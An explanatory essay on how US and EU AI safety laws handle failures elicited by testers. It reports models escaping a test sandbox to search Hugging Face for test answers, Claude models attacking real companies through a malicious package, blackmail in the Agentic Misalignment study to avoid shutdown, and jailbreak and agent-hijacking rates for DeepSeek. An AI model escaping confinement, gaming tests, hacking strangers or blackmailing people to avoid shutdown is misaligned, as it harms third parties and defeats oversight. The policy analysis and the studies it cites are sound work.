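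Under California's SB 53, anyone, including a developer's rival, can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional. The law requires the reporting form to cover the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not require the form to cover how many attempts it took to produce the failure or who paid for the test.

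An elicited failure can also be evidence that a company violated SB 53, even if the failure doesn't count as an incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must follow the safety framework they publish, so a rival's jailbreak might show that a company never applied a safeguard it had promised. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore break the law by dismissing a weapons jailbreak as fake when it knew the jailbreak was real.

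Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) puts the maximum penalty under the California law at $1 million per violation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and narrowed some categories of incident to cases of actual harm.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies California's definition, including the exclusion for evaluations, but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. It preserves a developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for the harm, but that argument would not excuse a missed report. The governor signed the amended act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*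 (2026).

The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, mostly bans intentional acts by developers, such as building a system in order to encourage suicide. A jailbroken answer is poor evidence of a developer's intent because it mainly shows what the tester intended.

The Texas defenses are broader. A company is not liable if another person uses its system in a prohibited way, or if it discovers its own violation through red teaming or through feedback from anyone who believes a violation has occurred. The text does not make the second defense conditional on fixing the violation, although the attorney general must always give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

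Read literally, the feedback defense could have the odd result of protecting a company that kept a chatbot available after being warned about it. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal sent Meta transcripts of a sexualized schoolgirl chatbot, which was still available two months later. The Texas law, which was not yet in force, bans intentionally distributing a system that holds sexual conversations while posing as a child. If the same thing happened now, and the company had first learned of the chatbot from the newspaper, it could argue that the warning protected it from liability. A court might avoid that result by treating the two months after the warning as a new violation, outside the defense because the company already knew about the chatbot.

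In Texas, an elicited failure can start an investigation even if it would not support a penalty. A consumer can complain about the failure through the attorney general's website, and the attorney general can then demand the company's performance metrics, the known limitations of its system and a description of its safeguards.

### When the test reached real companies

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters to measure how well the models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the only service connecting their isolated environment to the outside, reached the internet, and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to their test.

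California said the hack during OpenAI's test did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law does not expressly exclude this kind of evaluation, although KQED reported that it does. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and whether exploiting a software flaw counts as a "deceptive technique" is arguable. The incident more likely fell outside the law because nobody was hurt and the damage was not catastrophic.

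OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It found three breaches, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later a fourth. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The models were also running without the filters Anthropic puts on its public products.

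In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target.

The breaches were accidents during a test rather than elicited failures, because nobody set out to make Claude attack these companies. But Anthropic had asked for the hacking, removed the filters and wrongly told the models they were offline. A developer in that position can easily blame the test, and in July Anthropic largely did, calling the breaches closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend). It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped once it identified its target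 as real.

In September Anthropic withdrew much of that account. Its researchers had restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given stronger hints that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model kept attacking in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck, and relying on that one transcript could also have misled people in Anthropic's favor.

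Anthropic now attributes the breaches to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. It also regrets relying on Claude's statements to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

A model attacked a real organization in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic first reviewed, or about one in 23,500. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These figures are consistent with the low rate in the first review because the simulation recreates the unusual conditions in which the model had gone wrong. Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report a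 rate for ordinary use.

None of the four laws clearly required Anthropic to tell a government about the breaches. In California, Anthropic would not have needed the exclusion for evaluations, because it reported no injuries or catastrophic damage. It also found that Claude never tried to conceal its actions, which makes the deception category hard to apply. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these breaches or similar ones at Meta. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. On this reading, the report need not mention the breaches at either company.

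In Texas, the attorney general cannot seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. The EU AI Act exempts testing before a model's release, except testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a simulation accidentally connected to the internet. The European Commission also expects developers of the most capable models to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, so it might not let a developer rely on the exemption.

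Regulators would do better to draw the line according to where a test's effects end up. If everything the model touched belongs to the tester or to someone who agreed to take part, the failure is a test result. Once the model enters a stranger's computer, the stranger and the authorities need to know, regardless of the prompt. This rule would also cover government testers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by Britain's AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access.

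A wider duty to report would not have to penalize honest testing. SB 53 creates no new liability for the harm itself, according to its sponsor's press release on the California State Senate website. A developer would risk a penalty for hiding the breach but not for running the test.

### The US government tests DeepSeek

Governments also publish tests of products they would like people to avoid. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. On September 30, CAISI published a broader evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

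CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their downloadable weights rather than through DeepSeek's service. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

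Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That claim is much broader than CAISI's tests could support, because they covered only one Chinese company, and foreign AI also includes companies such as France's Mistral.

Critics, including the open-model developer Eric Hartford, objected that CAISI had found no spyware or backdoor in DeepSeek's models and had presented ordinary weaknesses of open models as a security threat. They have a point about the jailbreak figures, because a closed model reached through its developer's service may have filters that a downloaded model lacks. The comparison with gpt-oss is fairer, because people can download that too. Refusals also matter less for any downloadable model, since a criminal can retrain it not to refuse.

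The gap between 94% and 8% is still far too large to be chance. It is useful evidence about unskilled attackers who copy a known technique, but little evidence about experts, who have broken the safeguards of American models in hours. The hijacking result is probably the most important for users, such as a company choosing a model for its office assistant.

The test of political narratives is harder to interpret. It was fair for the American government to ask whether Chinese models repeat Chinese propaganda, but the Action Plan did not call for an equivalent test of whether American models repeat American propaganda. The "four times as many" figure therefore compares the models only on the kind of bias that Chinese models were most likely to show.

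CAISI also treats American and Chinese developers differently. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in their models so that the companies can fix them, but it published DeepSeek's weaknesses under a critical headline. Someone who read only the published evaluations would therefore be misled about which models have flaws, even if every figure was right.

CAISI's later evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was more mixed. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but behind the leading American ones. It also found that the model was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. An agency that wanted only to damage Chinese companies would probably have left out the English result. Outsiders can also check much of both evaluations, because the models' weights are public.

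### Senator Blackburn and Gemma

On October 30, 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote to Google's chief executive to complain about Gemma, a family of small open models. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma had generated a false story about a state trooper and a 1987 campaign for the state senate, with links that did not support it. Nobody had made such an accusation, and her campaign was in 1998.

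Blackburn called this defamation rather than a harmless hallucination, and said it was evidence of consistent bias against conservatives. She told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but developers could still use Gemma in other ways. Google said it had never meant Gemma to be a consumer tool for factual questions.

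The output was good evidence that Gemma could invent a serious crime and sources for it. The question was leading, but it did not supply the trooper, the year or the links. An ordinary voter might type that kind of question after hearing a rumor, so eliciting the failure took almost no effort. Google weakened its point about the intended audience by putting Gemma on a website where anyone with an account could ask it such questions.

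To support its claim of bias, the letter needed to compare how often Gemma invents accusations against Republicans and against other senators, but it did not. A tester could have asked Gemma the same question about all 100 senators. Suppose it invented an accusation against 20 of the 53 Republicans (38%) and 14 of the other 47 (30%). Even if party made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 40% of the time. Small models invent facts about many people, and a senator is naturally more likely to notice those about herself.

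No regulator tested Blackburn's claim, and nobody learned whether Gemma was biased. Google removed the model from AI Studio in response to a letter from Blackburn, who sits on the Senate committee that oversees the company. This was the quickest way to end an embarrassing story, but people who wanted to use Gemma there lost access.

### The charge that labs stage their own failures

Developers can also gain from failures in their own models. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. A month later, an Anthropic report about a cyberattack alarmed a senator, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." LeCun thought the aim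 was to regulate open models out of existence. He had an interest too, because Meta had released such models for years.

The best-known test with alarming results is Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which gave 16 models from several companies control of email at an invented firm. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

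These are attack success rates for a single story, though many people heard only the 96% figure. The researchers had deliberately limited the model's other options, and they acknowledged that putting the affair so close to the shutdown plan might have worked like Chekhov's gun, a detail included in a story because it will be used later. Anthropic also said it had seen no such behavior in real use.

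In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes to use language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace first thought that his chimpanzee, Nim, was making sentences. When he studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was largely responding to cues from his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming has similar flaws. It relies too much on anecdotes, describes models in human terms and often lacks a clear theory of what it is testing. The paper recommends proper control conditions and more careful language.

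The criticism is strong, and it comes from a government institute that itself looks for dangerous behavior in models. The criticism applies less well to some parts of the blackmail study. Anthropic had run a version with no threat of replacement and no conflict of goals, and the misbehavior practically disappeared. It also published its code so others could repeat the experiment.

Anthropic's researchers had a partial answer to the suspicion that the models were only playing along with an obvious story. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it said it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it said it was being tested. This suggests that staged tests understate the danger, if the model's statements are a guide to what it believed. Anthropic regretted making that same inference from statements to beliefs about the 2026 breaches.

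The breaches are a better answer to the critics because nobody staged them. They show that a model can harm strangers by pursuing a task too single-mindedly, but not that it will protect itself from shutdown, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether even this disclosure was marketing.

The accusation of regulatory capture is easier to judge by looking at the rules a company supports. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which imposes duties on Anthropic itself. The law applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Few small companies could afford to train such models, so the law seems unlikely to have been designed to hurt start-ups. But the Legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law required little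 new from them and made their competitors do the same.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI may have learned something from the hack, or it may have wanted to help write an amendment that was coming anyway.

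### What to demand before acting

A regulator should first have someone other than the original tester reproduce the failure. For a closed model, this requires the developer's cooperation or the power to compel it. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can review reports but has no express power to test models.

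Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, is an example of useful access. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the breaches, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. But Anthropic granted this access voluntarily and chose who would receive it, and a less willing company could refuse to give anyone access.

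The regulator should also ask for the same test on at least one comparable system. The US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 the day after Amazon shared its report of a jailbreak. Trying Amazon's examples on a few other public models first would probably have taken only hours, and would have shown whether a ban was likely to stop anyone from getting the same output.

A regulator that wants to know how often a failure occurs in ordinary use should ask the developer to search its records and explain how it searched, because searches miss things. Anthropic's first scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth breach, and the company found them only while assembling material for METR. Its next search began with roughly 481 million transcripts, but these came mainly from tests and training, so a regulator worried about harm to the public would need a similar search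 of customers' conversations, with protection for their privacy.

Finally, everyone who supplies evidence, including officials and outside experts, should disclose what they stand to gain. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it also lists its contributors' new jobs. One contributor now works for the emergency office that receives SB 53's reports, another works for Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group works for OpenAI. These jobs don't make their advice wrong, but readers can take them into account. California could ask for similar disclosure from anyone who reports an incident by adding two lines to its form, for the number of test attempts and who paid for them.
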